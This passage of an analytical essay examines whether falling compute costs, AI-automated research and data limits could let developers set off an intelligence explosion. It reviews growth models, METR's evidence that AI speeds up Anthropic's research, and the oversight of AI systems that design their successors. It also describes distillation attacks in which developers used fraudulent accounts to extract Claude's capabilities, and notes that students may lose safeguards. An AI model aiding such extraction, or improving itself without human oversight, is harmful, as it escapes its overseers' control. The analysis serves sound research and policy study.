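A model that is cheaper to train can be more expensive to use. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the latter released seven and a half months later. The newer model took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher on tests, but it was more expensive to run because it worked through problems step by step and so wrote much longer answers.

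Developers can also make the opposite trade, using more compute in training to make a model cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training compute can make a model about ten times cheaper to run. Prices for customers can therefore fall even when the training run was expensive. This trade is one reason the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level. Better chips and changes in sellers' pricing also contribute.

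*The Price of Progress*, another 2025 study by Gundlach and others, accounts for the length of the answers. Scher reports that it found the price of reaching a given test result fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of about 3. At that pace, a running cost of $1 billion a year would fall to $1 million in three to four years. Running costs therefore seem to be falling about as fast as training costs.

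Running costs matter more for some uses than for others. Scher cites an experiment in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, which a criminal could easily afford. An intelligence explosion would need many copies of a model running continuously, so running costs could be a serious obstacle.

Headline training costs, like DeepSeek's for V3, also leave out failed experiments. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Developers need expensive tests to find out which ones work at large scale, though a later developer who knows what worked can skip many of those tests.

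The compute figure for a distilled model can omit an even larger amount of earlier compute. DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance and needed only 3% of its training compute. That 3% doesn't include the compute Google had already used to train BERT. A follower may never have to train the original model, but somebody has to train it before the follower can start. So distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce a known capability without helping a small developer reach a new one first.

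Some of these extra costs would only delay the fall. If a whole project always costs ten times as much as its final training run, then at the 6× rate it reaches a given price about a year later than the training run does. Costs that don't fall with the price of compute matter more. If a project needs a team of engineers who cost $5 million, its total cost will never fall below $5 million, however cheap the training becomes. That would stop a hobbyist but not a well-funded company, and the argument holds if even one such company is careless.

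## Whether compute limits stop an intelligence explosion

A developer that can train a powerful model may still have too few chips to set off an intelligence explosion. It would need enough to run many copies of the model as researchers, test their ideas, and train the successors they design. Whether a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion depends largely on how far extra AI researchers can make up for it.

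### Three uses for the same chips

Besides training compute, a developer needs experiment compute for the trial runs that show which ideas work, and inference compute to run its AI researchers. These uses draw on the same supply of chips, so a developer that runs more AI researchers has fewer chips left for their experiments.

In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays fixed. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, the same inference chips can run ten times as many AI researchers of a given ability. But suppose a proper test of a new idea takes a training run nearly as large as the one that produced the best current model. Developers tend to make that run about as large as their chips allow, so better algorithms would give them ten times as many researchers but no more of these tests.

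The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that bottlenecks of this kind would hold back an intelligence explosion. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. An economic model of AI research has a parameter for each objection, which makes it easier to see what the objections rule out.

### A growth equation for algorithms

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe how fast a company's algorithms improve:

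dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and θ is a constant. F combines compute and labour into a single measure of research effort.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. At λ = 0.5, quadrupling research effort only doubles the speed of progress. The exponent φ describes how the difficulty of finding ideas changes. If φ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last, as Thorstad expects.

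Suppose someone then invents an AI that can do everything a human researcher does. Research labour becomes

L = H + A K_inf / c

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is inference compute and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher at the starting level of efficiency. This closes the loop, because better algorithms mean more AI researchers, who improve the algorithms further.

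The formula for research effort is

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily labour can replace compute. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either limits how much the other can contribute. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).

The table shows how much σ matters when compute stays fixed and labour grows. In this illustration, γ is 0.5 and the company starts with one unit of each input, so research effort also starts at 1.

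| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu define an explosion as explosive growth in A, meaning that its growth rate keeps rising without limit. The condition for this depends on σ:

| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
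| Exactly 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is above 1, research effort eventually depends almost entirely on AI labour, so it grows in proportion to A. The speed of progress is then proportional to A^(φ+λ). Dividing by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(φ+λ−1) and rises as A rises if φ + λ is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, labour contributes only its share of research effort, 1 − γ, so the condition is harder to meet.

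When σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. The growth rate can then keep rising only if ideas get easier to find, which requires φ above 1. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, because if φ were above 1, a fixed team of human researchers could cause an explosion without any AI.

Suppose φ is 0.7 and both λ and γ are 0.5. If σ is above 1, the relevant sum is 1.2 and an explosion occurs. If σ is exactly 1, the sum is 0.95 and no explosion occurs. If σ is below 1, no explosion occurs either, because φ is only 0.7.

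### Two answers from four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the way OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research spending between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace labour with compute will use much more compute per employee. The strength of this response is σ. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. (The years they list for the four companies add up to only 25.)

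Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. This would make compute and labour strong substitutes, so an explosion would require only that φ + λ > 1. They cite earlier research that found this condition possible, though the evidence was mixed.

But a unit of compute may buy less useful research as models grow. A test that was informative for GPT-2 might reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which research needs experiments near the frontier, and measured their number as

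E = x K / K_train

K_train is the compute used for training, and x is how many times smaller a test can be than a full-size run and still predict its results. If a test a thousandth of the size is enough, x is 1,000.

This version put σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows.

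The results differ because the price of a unit of compute fell sharply relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages as frontier training runs rapidly grew. Over the same period, wages made up a falling share of research spending. When companies spend a growing share of their money on something, they are probably using it to replace something else if its price is falling, but probably can't do without it if its price is rising.

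Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. The first uses better data, but adjusting for the size of training runs changed it completely, which shouldn't have happened if it were right. The second depends heavily on a guess about research compute, which the companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so the estimate could be badly wrong.

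They also had to use headcounts that include staff who don't do research, and to estimate many of the wages from job postings and salary websites. All the data come from a period when people did nearly all the research, so they can't show directly what would happen if the number of researchers rose a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same.

### How much progress a bottleneck would allow

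Even if σ is below 1, AI could speed up research a great deal. In the illustration with σ at 0.8, unlimited labour raises research effort 16-fold, and with λ at 0.5 this makes progress four times as fast. At σ = 0.9 the ceiling is 512-fold, and progress could be about 23 times as fast. Two years of advances would then take about a month, at least until ideas became harder to find. This would meet Chan and colleagues' standard of compressing years of progress into months, but it would not be an explosion by Whitfill and Wu's definition.

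Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, replied to the bottleneck objection in a 2025 LessWrong post. He argues that economists' estimates of σ come mostly from ordinary industries and may not apply to AI research with vastly more labour. He also thinks that abundant, very capable researchers would get more out of each experiment, for example by choosing them more carefully.

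In Whitfill and Wu's terms, Davidson's argument about experiments would be strongest if AI researchers kept raising x by getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. A fixed stock of chips would then support more and more useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, and a fixed x makes no difference to whether there is an explosion. There is some reason to doubt that x could rise far, because developers have found that many improvements work in small models but not in large ones. An AI that was better than people at predicting which improvements would work in large models could ease the bottleneck considerably, but might not remove it.

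Thorstad also points to physical limits. Because of them, A can't grow without bound, so any explosion has to end. But growth that stopped after a million-fold improvement would still be an explosion for practical purposes, so this objection is weaker than the ones about bottlenecks and ideas.

### Capability and efficiency

Whitfill and Wu assume an AI that can fully replace a human researcher. Tadepalli considers whether progress could take off while people still do part of the work. He divides research into many tasks and defines capability as the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

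He separates the two because many weak researchers can't always replace a strong one. Many economic models of research imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to running many copies of a weak AI.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. In Tadepalli's calibration, AI that can do half the tasks could raise research capacity at most about sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour. If it could do 90% of them, the limit would be about 370-fold, because people could concentrate on the remaining 10%.

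If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. Suppose a company's chips can do as much work as its human staff. Teaching the AI new tasks can then at most double the company's research capacity, even if the AI learns to do nearly everything.

Tadepalli gives the strength of each effect as a ratio:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

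A 1% improvement in technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ has the same role as before. But σ here measures how readily one research task can replace another, not how readily labour can replace compute. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61.

Efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the equivalent number for the limit that human-only tasks place on research. A software intelligence explosion occurs if both are above 1. Each round of research then adds more than enough research capacity for the next, even though ideas are getting harder to find.

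Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. He bases this partly on time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled every four to seven months.

His estimate for efficiency returns is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both point estimates are above 1, but both intervals extend below it. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. So the wide disagreement about how quickly algorithms improve affects estimates of how likely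 an explosion is, as well as estimates of the price of a training run.

A ratio barely above 1 also wouldn't produce a very dramatic explosion. By Tadepalli's formula, if the lower ratio stayed at 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5%. At a ratio of 2, each doubling would double the growth rate.

Tadepalli deliberately leaves out shortages of training and experiment compute, so the 49% isn't a real-world forecast either. He cites Whitfill and Wu's finding that experiments could be a strong bottleneck. If they are, the chance of a software explosion is lower than in his simulations.

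Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, are more sceptical about the present. They model AI progress as a network of feedback loops, in which the overall acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities along each loop. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI raised research output by 0.8%, and a 1% rise in research output improved AI by 0.9%. The original 1% improvement would lead to a further 0.72%, then 0.52%, and so on, with the gains shrinking towards zero and totalling about 3.6%, including the original 1%. The process would sustain itself only if the product of the elasticities were at least 1.

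Their rough calculation in September 2026 suggested that the loops were not yet strong enough for this but seemed to be getting stronger. They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities, since AI might keep improving on AI research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work.

Chan and colleagues are more concerned about the effects of full automation. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and Chan and colleagues think automation could add the equivalent of millions more. They say preliminary evidence suggests the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. But how much the extra researchers would help depends on σ. In the earlier table, when σ is 0.5, increasing the number of researchers beyond a hundredfold adds almost nothing.

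### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI systems now do a substantial share of the work at leading companies. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days.

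These figures show how much work AI does, not how much faster research has become. They may also leave out the hardest parts of research. In *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement when it has to choose goals. Claude is still much better at fixing a problem it is given, as a junior engineer does, than at deciding which problems are worth solving, as a senior engineer does.

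People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. In a later study, METR (2026) estimated that some of the same developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less. METR thought that AI had probably sped up developers by late 2025. It also thought the true effect could be much larger than it measured, because of which developers and tasks had dropped out of the study.

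Kwa (2026) tried to infer the effect from how much code people produce. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. But in every model Kwa tried, coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, which may not be true when an AI writes it. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

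The best evidence so far comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the report of which is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

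The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate was very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Most of the benefit came from AI assisting people rather than working alone.

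Staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence. People had answered informal polls without much thought, and making each person faster at their own work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. If everyone writes code faster but still waits a week for an experiment to finish, much of the gain disappears.

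METR's estimate could be too high or too low. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, gives the full list of reasons. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and AI may not have caused some of the acceleration. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated real-world impact.

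The move to reasoning models is another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. A new kind of model can speed up progress for a while without any feedback loop. But reasoning models were already spreading during METR's comparison period, so they probably don't explain all of the later change.

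The writer Ramez Naam asked in September 2026 where the intelligence explosion was, and pointed to flat results on OpenAI's own research tasks. Mowshowitz agrees that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. METR's estimate depends partly on several models that Anthropic had not released. This weakens Naam's case, but outsiders can't check the evidence from those models.

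METR's finding suggests that AI labour is already useful enough to matter with the chips Anthropic has. But doubling the pace of progress isn't an explosion, because the pace could stay at twice its old level. The finding also isn't a test of a software explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed, because Anthropic's compute was still growing. That growth could help the company even if it was no faster than before.

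METR also looked for the bottlenecks that worry Thorstad. It found no evidence that shortages of training compute, experiment compute, data or new algorithms would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. If they won't, a low σ isn't yet a serious constraint on Anthropic. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it wasn't confident in its final conclusion.

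Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, since instructions for automating research might be among the most dangerous knowledge to publish, but the public has to trust METR on much of its assessment.

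Anthropic's own assessments have been less alarming. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR also thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the risk. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report also understated the acceleration.

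UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* describes Anthropic's updated filing for its planned share sale. The company told investors it might soon reach its internal threshold for sharply accelerated progress, but had not found that any current model exceeded it. It admitted that it had not always noticed such accelerations promptly and might miss one in the future. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, that the company has already crossed the threshold.

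The filing also said that Anthropic doesn't currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight. But the company has a strong incentive to get close to doing so. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original version of the filing as saying that "closing the loop" is central to Anthropic's business and that the company will lose to rivals if it fails.

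METR's report changed some forecasts considerably. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median forecast for an AI able to take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Moving a forecast that far seems to put a lot of weight on one company's benchmark scores over a single year. The arrival of such an AI would also satisfy only the starting condition in Whitfill and Wu's model, and we still wouldn't know the value of σ.

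### A developer with a hundredth of the chips

Anthropic has far more chips than most careless latecomers would have. To see how much this matters, take the case where σ and φ + λ are both above 1, so that an explosion is possible. Once AI researchers do nearly all the work, research effort is proportional to A times C, where C is the developer's stock of compute. The growth equation becomes

dA/dt = B C^λ A^(φ+λ)

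where B collects the constants. Let ε stand for φ + λ − 1, which is positive here. Starting from quality A₀, the time needed to reach any higher quality A is

t = (A₀^(−ε) − A^(−ε)) / (ε B C^λ)

As A increases, A^(−ε) shrinks toward zero, so the time never exceeds a fixed limit, which is why the growth is explosive. Compute appears only as C^λ in the denominator, so the time is proportional to C^(−λ). If λ is 0.5, having 100 times less compute makes the time 100^0.5, or 10, times as long.

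The table shows how long a poorer developer would take to make the progress that a leader makes in one year.

| Compute compared with the leader | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2 years | 3.2 years | 10 years |
| One hundredth | 4 years | 10 years | 100 years |
| One ten-thousandth | 16 years | 100 years | 10,000 years |

The poorer developer loses least when λ is low, because the leader's extra researchers then mostly duplicate one another's work. For a hobbyist, though, the delay could be enormous. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reckons that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do. At that ratio and λ = 0.5, a year's progress at such a company would take an outsider a century.

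These figures assume that both developers start with equally good algorithms and an AI that can already replace human researchers. They also assume that both divide their compute in the same way, never add to it, and learn nothing from anyone else. A fixed stock of compute is unrealistic over ten years. If the poorer developer's compute doubled every two years, roughly as fast as chips have been getting cheaper, the wait would fall from ten years to about six. Copying other developers' improvements would shorten it further.

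If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling proportional to experiment compute. A developer with a hundredth of the compute therefore has a ceiling a hundred times lower, and at λ = 0.5 it still progresses ten times slower. If φ is also below 1, neither developer gets an intelligence explosion, because the growth rate eventually falls however many AI researchers they run.

Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion don't include how much compute a developer has, so in their model a shortage of chips can't prevent an explosion at a poor company while allowing one at a rich company. That would require a minimum scale below which the process can't start or continue. For instance, training an AI researcher, or its first few successors, might take more compute than the poor company could ever assemble. The derivation leaves out this possibility because it assumes the poor company starts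 with a finished AI researcher.

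## Whether data limits hold followers back

A developer with enough chips and the published algorithms still needs data to train a model. The public web is finite, and the leading developers also use data that nobody else has. A shortage of data might therefore keep followers behind the leaders, or stop the leaders before their AI could set off an intelligence explosion. These two claims need different evidence, because only followers can learn from a more advanced developer's models.

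### What developers train on

A model gets most of its general knowledge from pre-training on public text, including web pages, Wikipedia and computer code. Anyone can collect this text, and a newcomer may not need to, because collections such as RefinedWeb and RedPajama are already public and contain trillions of words.

Licensed and expert-written data cost money. Publishers sell access to books and news archives, and specialist firms hire programmers, doctors and mathematicians to write out solutions to hard problems. Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies gives an idea of the prices (Lichtenberg 2026). A less careful developer might use pirated copies without worrying about being sued.

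Records of product use show what customers ask for, which answers they accept and where an AI agent gets stuck. A company needs customers to collect these records, so the leaders have far more of them than a newcomer does. However, privacy promises limit which records the leaders can train on.

In reinforcement learning, a task environment gives the model a task and some tools, then scores the result. It might contain a copy of a software project with a known bug, and tests that pass only once the model has fixed it. Some environments are public, but the leading companies also build their own or buy them from suppliers such as Mechanize. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes China's suppliers of environments and expert data as relatively underdeveloped.

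### When public text runs out

The best-known forecasts come from Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2026. They later pushed the date back, partly because developers had learned to use their text better and to train on it several times (Fortune, 2024).

In the 2024 version, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the searchable web held about 510 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be anywhere from a quarter of that to four times as much. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about 0.8 words. They judged that 10% to 40% of this text was good enough to use, and that training on it repeatedly could be as useful as having three to five times as much text.

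After these adjustments, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens. The largest known training sets contained roughly 10 trillion and were growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years, which fits the median forecast of 2028, within a full range of 2026 to 2032.

Elon Musk has claimed that AI companies have exhausted all human data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* cites both and argues that this is the wrong way to think about the problem. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the data has run out, because the leading companies rarely disclose what they train on.

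Recent research has looked for ways to get more out of the same text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which training on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as using new text, but the gains shrank quickly after that. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that more repetition eventually makes a model worse because it overfits (roughly, it memorises its training text). They prevented this with a much stronger penalty on large weights, and they also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that together these changes would match the usual method's results with about a fifth of the text.

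If this held for the largest models, it would postpone the shortage by about two years, given how fast training sets have grown. But the main experiments used only 200 million tokens, and Kim and colleagues extrapolated to larger amounts. They also cite estimates that each year web text grows by only 3%, while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) proposes a language model that learns to fill in hidden words throughout a passage instead of predicting the next one. Like Kim and colleagues' method, it needs less text but more compute. Both methods suit a company with more chips than text, but a latecomer is more likely to be short of chips than of text.

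A latecomer also needs less text in the first place. Villalobos and colleagues use a rule of thumb that training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, and that a given amount of compute goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter. With C operations, the best number of tokens is then

D = √(20C/6)

A developer with a hundredth of the compute therefore needs only a tenth of the text. For GPT-4, which used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the formula gives about 13 trillion tokens, well within the estimated stock. The leaders would run out of public text first, and if this slowed them, followers could catch up more easily.

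### Text written by models

Developers can also train on synthetic data, which are examples written by a model and are plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. By comparison, they calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words in a year, and that their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

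If developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, the new models' text tends to decline in quality, becoming more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human writing reduces the problem.

Synthetic data work much better when a program can check them. Suppose a model solves a typical hard mathematics problem on 20% of its attempts. Ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of including at least one right answer. A program can discard the wrong answers, and the developer trains the model on the rest. Without the check, 80% of the answers used for training would be wrong.

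Google DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn Go and chess by playing against itself because the rules always determine who has won. Programmers can similarly check code by running tests. But no program can reliably tell whether an essay is wise or a line of research is worth pursuing, and Villalobos and colleagues left open whether synthetic data would be as useful for such work. Checking also helps only if the model sometimes succeeds, because a model that fails a problem in all 10,000 attempts has produced no correct solution to train on.

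*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) describes a method of adding model-written reasoning to ordinary documents. Two models of the same size each trained for 40 billion tokens, using the same 10 billion tokens of documents. One went through the documents four times, while the other went through them once with the reasoning added. The first model's scores levelled off or rose slowly as it ran out of new text, while the second's kept improving, most clearly in mathematics. But both models started from scratch, so an already trained model must have written the reasoning, and some of the gain may have come from that model's abilities.

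### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation lets a follower benefit from a leader's private data without ever seeing it. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, calls the stronger model the teacher and the one that learns from it the student. The process usually goes like this:

1. The developer prepares prompts that call for the skill it wants.
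2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, including any visible reasoning.
3. It removes duplicates and mistakes, sometimes with the teacher's help.
4. It trains the student to produce the same answers.
5. It may then give the student new problems and have the teacher grade its attempts.

Distillation mainly transfers the skills that the prompts call for. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, a single model distilled from a group of eight kept 83% of the group's advantage over the best ordinary model of its own size. But the student's developer doesn't get the teacher's weights or learn how to train such a model from scratch, and still needs a good base model and the chips to train it.

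The student may not acquire the teacher's safeguards either. Training on thousands of answers about programming will improve its programming, but those answers contain few examples of when to refuse a request. Imitation is also unlikely to take the student far beyond its teacher, though later reinforcement learning might.

Distillation takes much less data than pre-training. According to CNAS, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens of worked answers, less than 0.05% of the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3.

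### Allegations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. It said it had identified each developer with high confidence from technical records and, in some cases, information from other companies.

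Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom CNAS cites, estimates that 16 million exchanges amount to 150–400 billion tokens. The table divides his estimate among the developers, on the assumption that their exchanges were equally long.

| Developer | Exchanges | Skills it sought, according to Anthropic | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | 1.4–3.8 billion |
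| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision | 32–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | 120–325 billion |

CNAS writes that even if the three developers had shared the tokens, the amount would exceed R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude". An equal split would give each 8 to 21 times as many tokens as that dataset, which is closer to one order of magnitude. But the split was far from equal, and DeepSeek's share would be smaller than the dataset. The February figures suggest that distillation could have helped MiniMax a great deal, though they are weak evidence that it explains DeepSeek's success.

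Anthropic's later figures are much larger. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a June letter linking 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba's AI lab. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that by September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and over 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek.

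Anthropic is not neutral, since it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling chips to China. CNN asked the three developers for comment in February, but *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) quotes no reply from them.

In July, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build its Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied the accusation in a statement but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

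On 8 September three US agencies, including the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as common practice. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls it a widely accepted technique. Pointing out that distillation is common doesn't answer Anthropic's complaint that these companies did it covertly and against its terms, since Anthropic agrees that the technique is often legitimate.

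The evidence about Kimi K3 was also disputed. In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that several AI experts thought US officials had not justified their accusation. A Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained K3 in the 15 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. The timing is a fair objection to the claim that Moonshot used Fable 5, but the company could have used earlier models.

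OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By the end of September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Less evidence comes from outside the American companies. The Jamestown Foundation, another Washington think tank, found Chinese research that openly describes distilling the reasoning of Western models. This shows that some Chinese researchers use this method, but not how much the accused companies gained from it. CNAS also cites limited tests by Epoch AI in which distillation improved models' scores on particular benchmarks.

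To measure the gain directly, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS thinks that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It also observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would Chinese developers concentrating on the more useful skills.

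### Whether a follower can catch up

Pilz and colleagues point out that if one developer held most of the high-quality data, falling compute costs would do less to help its rivals. Private environments and records of product use could give the leaders this advantage, but distillation weakens it. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has distilled a leader's model, other Chinese developers can freely distil that developer's models, so the skills can spread to companies that never used the original.

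Leaders can make distillation harder. EconoTimes reports that, according to Anthropic's early results in October, new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. A 90% cut to 150–400 billion tokens would leave 15–40 billion, still more than R1's dataset, while a 99% cut would leave only 1.5–4 billion. The difference is important, and nobody outside the company has confirmed either percentage.

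A leader can also keep its best model for its own use, which prevents followers from distilling it because they can't query it. If the first AI able to replace human researchers stayed inside one company, followers would need other data to train their own. But they could build many of the necessary task environments themselves, because much AI research involves code and test scores that a program can check.

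Missing data is therefore more likely to delay a well-funded follower than to stop it, especially because a follower doesn't have to match the leaders to start an intelligence explosion.

### Experiments as data

The leaders can't solve a data shortage by distilling a stronger model. In 2023 Dario Amodei estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt AI scaling. METR has since found no evidence that data would significantly hold back Anthropic over the next year. A shortage of human text alone also seems unlikely to prevent an intelligence explosion, because models can keep learning from checkable tasks, and AI research offers many of them.

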